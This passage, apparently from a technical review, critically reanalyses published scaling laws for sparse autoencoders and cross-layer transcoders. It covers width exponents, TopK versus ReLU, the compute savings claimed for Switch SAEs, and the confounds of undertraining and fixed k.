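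Koriagin and colleagues also tested predictability more directly by fitting the law to the three narrower dictionaries and predicting the error of the widest. The prediction worked at 1.28 billion tokens but was less accurate at the smaller budgets, where the widest SAE was undertrained.

The Gemma 2 SAEs provide evidence from many more layers, although Google did not match their training budgets for convergence. In the SAEs that Zaher and colleagues analysed, error at 50 active latents fell from the smaller to the larger of the two common widths at 66 of 68 layers, but the rate varied widely. A researcher can therefore expect error to fall smoothly with width at a new site, but needs to measure how fast.

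### The fall is steeper at larger k

The GPT-4 law's width exponent rises from 0.163 at k = 32 to 0.221 at k = 128. This rise does not depend much on whether the fitted floor is right, because the slope of the total error at 32,768 latents also rises, from 0.094 to 0.121.

The learning rates are a minor weakness. Gao and colleagues averaged their learning-rate trends over k, so some of their SAEs may have trained at the wrong rate. But if the rate was off by the same factor at every width, the slope would barely change.

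Short training could produce the same trend artificially. In runs of equal length, wide SAEs with a small k have learned from the fewest examples per latent. Their errors will be too high, which flattens the small-k curves and makes the large-k curves look steeper. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by training to convergence. Studies that trained for a fixed number of steps, including the one on text embeddings, did not avoid it.

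### Text-embedding exponents of 0.12 to 0.18

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on the vectors an OpenAI embedding model produces from scientific paper abstracts, one vector per abstract. The data covered 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics and 153,000 in computer science. The five SAE widths ranged from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and every SAE trained for about 13,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. The researchers found that the learning rate had no significant effect on the final loss, and no latents were dead at the end of training.

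The paper lists the error of every SAE, so anyone can refit the exponents. The next table compares the reported exponents with those from straight-line fits to the logarithms of the errors.

| k | Astrophysics, reported | Astrophysics, refitted | Computer science, reported | Computer science, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
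| 128 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The standard errors of the refitted exponents are about 0.01 to 0.02. The overall range of 0.12 to 0.18 holds up, but the rise with k is clear only for computer science. For astrophysics, the exponent at k = 128 is about the same as at the smallest k. One cause is that the error rose from 0.1033 to 0.1048 when the width grew from 4,608 to 6,144. A wider SAE should not do worse at the same k, so noise or incomplete training must have affected at least one of these runs.

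The GPT-4 law gives effective exponents of 0.09 at k = 16 and 0.14 at k = 128 over the same widths. The computer-science exponents are higher but rise by a similar amount. Since all these SAEs trained for the same number of steps, some of that rise could come from undertraining at small k.

Repeated data is a more serious problem. With batches of 1,024, the runs made about 50 passes over the astrophysics abstracts and 88 over the computer-science ones. The widest SAE had one latent for every 12 computer-science abstracts. The appendix lists the errors as "final training metrics", which suggests they come from the same abstracts the SAEs trained on. If so, a wider SAE could lower its error partly by fitting individual abstracts, and the exponent would overstate the benefit of width on new text.

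When Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama with 128 passes over one million activations, going from 16,000 to 64,000 latents lowered the error on unseen activations by only 1.4 percent, an effective exponent of 0.01. With 128 million unique activations and the same total training, the exponent was 0.05. Repetition may matter less for the embedding SAEs, because abstracts from a single field may need less variety than general text. Measuring their error on unseen abstracts would show whether it does.

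The paper also reports that error falls with compute, with exponents between 0.11 and 0.16. This largely restates the width law, because every SAE trained for the same number of steps. Compute for a full run therefore grows in proportion to width, and the two exponents should be nearly equal. Neither exponent reliably predicts error for larger dictionaries, because a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to show whether error levels off. The researchers describe their SAEs as small and say that general text embeddings would need wider ones.

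### TopK against ReLU

Undertraining of the ReLU baselines is unlikely to explain the steeper line that Gao and colleagues reported for TopK on GPT-2 small. Each baseline made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, about 51 billion in total, more than the 40 billion used to train the 16-million-latent SAE. Gao and colleagues also reset the baselines' dead latents four times, at intervals of 12,500 or 25,000 steps. Even with the longer interval, the last reset came about a quarter of the way through the run, so the reset latents had plenty of time to train.

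The coarse learning-rate grids and, to a lesser extent, the interpolation to 128 active latents are weaker points. It is hard to say whether they could account for the result, because the text describes the TopK line as steeper but gives neither exponent.

The sparsity penalty shrinks latent activations, so a ReLU SAE can activate the right latents and still reconstruct the input badly. Suppose that ReLU and TopK SAEs learn equally good dictionaries and that, without shrinkage, the error of both falls from 0.20 with an exponent of 0.16 as width grows. If shrinkage adds 0.02 to the ReLU error at every width, its effective exponent over a 32-fold range drops to 0.14. TopK would then really scale better, since its reconstructions are more accurate, but its steeper slope would not mean that it uses extra latents better.

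A method from Gao and colleagues could separate the two effects. It freezes the set of active latents on each input and then finds the activation values that minimise the error. In ReLU SAEs this tends to increase the activations, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. The adjustment closes only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage does not fully explain the difference in error. Applying the method at every width would show how much of the difference in slope remains.

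Other researchers have compared the designs only at single widths, so their results don't test the slope. Mudide and colleagues found lower errors for TopK than for ReLU on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents. For cross-layer transcoders, Zhuo and colleagues measured an FVU of 27.6 percent with a separate TopK in each layer and 32.2 percent with JumpReLU, even though JumpReLU used more active latents. Much of that gap may come from JumpReLU having fewer working latents, since 41 percent of its latents were dead, compared with 3 percent for TopK. The evidence for the claim about steepness therefore still comes from one layer of one small model.

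### Larger subject models

The evidence that larger models need wider SAEs and have worse exponents comes from SAEs with k = 32, which Gao and colleagues trained on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture. The paper doesn't report the sizes of these models, or the learning rates and shares of dead latents for the SAEs trained on them. The notation suggests that these SAEs were trained to convergence.

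The main difficulty is that k stayed at 32 while the models grew. A larger model may use more concepts to process each token, in which case 32 latents cover a smaller part of its activity. The joint law gives a rough idea of what would follow. Suppose that 32 latents do as much for a larger model as 16 do for a smaller one:

| | k = 32 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Width exponent | 0.163 | 0.133 |
| Error at 32,768 latents | 0.474 | 0.522 |
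| Width needed for an error of 0.474 | 32,768 | about 115,000 |

The larger model would need an SAE 3.5 times as wide and would have a worse exponent, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues observed. The fixed k could therefore account for both parts of the claim. Gao and colleagues accurately state that their result holds when k is constant, and this is the relevant comparison for a researcher who can examine only a set number of latents per token. The result does not show that larger models would scale worse if k grew with them.

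Results from open models support the first part. With 32,000 latents on layers near the middle of each network, Koriagin and colleagues measured an FVU of 0.204 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.257 for Qwen3-8B, 26 percent higher. They report no adjustment of k for model size, so the same explanation applies. They also used only one width per model, so their results provide no evidence about exponents.

The Gemma 2 data suggest that model size has no large effect on the exponent separate from curvature. The curvature formula that Zaher and colleagues fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B exponents almost as well as one fitted to the 9B model (an R² of 0.920 against 0.929). Using the 9B formula on the 2B model also lowered R² by only 0.009. A large separate effect would make each formula consistently too high or too low for the other model. Size could still matter indirectly if larger models have more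 strongly curved activations. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and their exponents come from different pairs of widths.

### Compute savings from Switch SAEs

The roughly tenfold saving that Mudide and colleagues report for Switch SAEs rests on an estimate of the number of operations per token:

TopK: 6 · 2nd

Switch: 6 · (dN + 2nd/N)

where n is the total width, d is the activation dimension and N is the number of experts. The term dN is the cost of the router. At equal width, a Switch SAE therefore costs roughly 1/N as much as a TopK SAE. It also has a higher error at equal width, so it must be wider to catch up, and the saving at equal error is always less than N. With 8 experts the saving cannot reach a factor of ten, which means that the headline figure must come from the SAEs with 64.

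Every SAE in the comparison trained for 100,000 steps, or about 820 million tokens, so compute varied only with width and the results do not trace a full L(C) frontier. Varying the training length as well could make the saving larger or smaller. Mudide and colleagues describe the SAEs in their equal-width comparison as converged, but they used the same number of steps at every width.

The Switch SAE paper scaled the learning rate as 1/√n, a reasonable choice, but took the rule from Gao and colleagues' TopK experiments. It used neither AuxK nor resets for dead latents. If the widest TopK baselines had many dead latents, their errors would be too high and the Switch SAEs would look better than they should.

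The saving also depends on how compute is counted. For 24,576 latents and 64 experts, the formulas give a 59-fold saving at equal width. But they assume dense matrix multiplication, whereas Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive latents in nearly every step except the encoder's first pass. With such code, the saving at this width would be roughly 30- to 40-fold.

Generating the activations also takes compute. Running GPT-2 small up to layer 8 takes about 110 million operations per token, compared with 226 million for the dense SAE and 4 million for the Switch SAE. If a researcher generates new activations for each run, the Switch SAE reduces total compute only about threefold. Storing and reusing activations avoids most of this extra computation. With a million latents, the SAE accounts for most of the compute, and the reduction returns to nearly 40-fold even without reuse.

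Mudide and colleagues also tested other sites at a single width, with 8 experts and k = 64. They conclude that the loss of accuracy at equal width is minimal for the residual stream but significant for attention and MLP outputs. The contrast is smaller when the results are expressed as unexplained variance:

| Site | Explained by TopK | Explained by Switch | Extra unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
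| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 18% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 28% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 15% |

Because of rounding, the true figure in the first row could be anywhere from 9 to 29 percent. Even so, the residual stream looks nearly unaffected mainly because its explained variance is already so high. As described earlier, a single easily reconstructed direction can account for most of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream.

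These results also allow a separate estimate of the compute saved. With Gao and colleagues' exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, an SAE must be nearly twice as wide to make up for 18 percent more error. A Switch SAE with 8 experts would then need about a quarter of the compute to match a TopK SAE, which is a substantial reduction but well short of tenfold.

Duplicate latents explain only part of the lost accuracy. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 percent of decoder directions had a near-copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), while TopK SAEs had almost none. With an exponent of 0.26, losing 10 percent of the width would raise the error by about 3 percent. The rest must come from looser overlap between experts or from the restriction to one expert per input. Mudide and colleagues call the weaker performance at equal size the design's most significant limitation.

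### The cross-layer transcoder law

Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance Seed trained their transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The transcoders had between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer, with an average of 10 active. All models used the same peak learning rate and 3.2 billion tokens. The fit is a straight line with no floor.

Not tuning the learning rate probably has little effect on the exponent over such a short range of widths. Under the 1/√n rule, the best learning rate changes only by a factor of two between the narrowest and widest models. With the sensitivity assumed earlier, a fixed rate would shift the exponent by about 0.01. Zhuo and colleagues chose the token budget because the loss had levelled off by then, but the learning rate was falling towards a tenth of its peak, which weakens the evidence of convergence. If the widest model still had 2 percent of excess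 error, the true exponent would be about 0.17.

The measured slope is therefore a fair summary of the range that Zhuo and colleagues covered, but it provides little evidence about wider dictionaries, for which the floor matters most. They explain that the resources needed for training kept them from going further, because the decoder grows with the square of the number of layers.

They describe their exponent as being of the same order as those implied by the GPT-4 law over a comparable range. That is a fair description, but a closer comparison is not possible because k and width mean different things in the two designs. A cross-layer transcoder builds each layer's output from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones. The last layer can draw on all 360 active latents and on the dictionaries of all 36 layers. The GPT-4 law gives different answers depending on which of these numbers go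 into it:

| Active latents counted | Dictionary counted | Effective exponent under the GPT-4 law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One layer | 0.07 |
| 360 | One layer | 0.15 |
| 360 | All 36 layers | 0.09 |

With k = 10 and the floor removed, the law's exponent is 0.11. The measured 0.16 is higher than any of these values, but this does not show that transcoders scale better than SAEs. Gao and colleagues probably fitted the law over a range that excludes k = 360, and transcoders, unlike SAEs, do not reconstruct their own inputs. The GPT-4 exponent of 0.163 at k = 32 is close to the measured 0.16, but it describes only the reducible error, whereas the transcoder exponent describes the total error.

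The transcoder exponent also combines 36 curves, because Zhuo and colleagues average the FVU over all layers. In their version with a separate TopK for each layer, the FVU was above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 and 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers. The slope of the average depends mostly on the layers with the largest errors, so the exponent of 0.16 mainly reflects the middle layers. Publishing the 36 curves separately would show whether the exponent varies with depth as much as it does for the Gemma SAEs.
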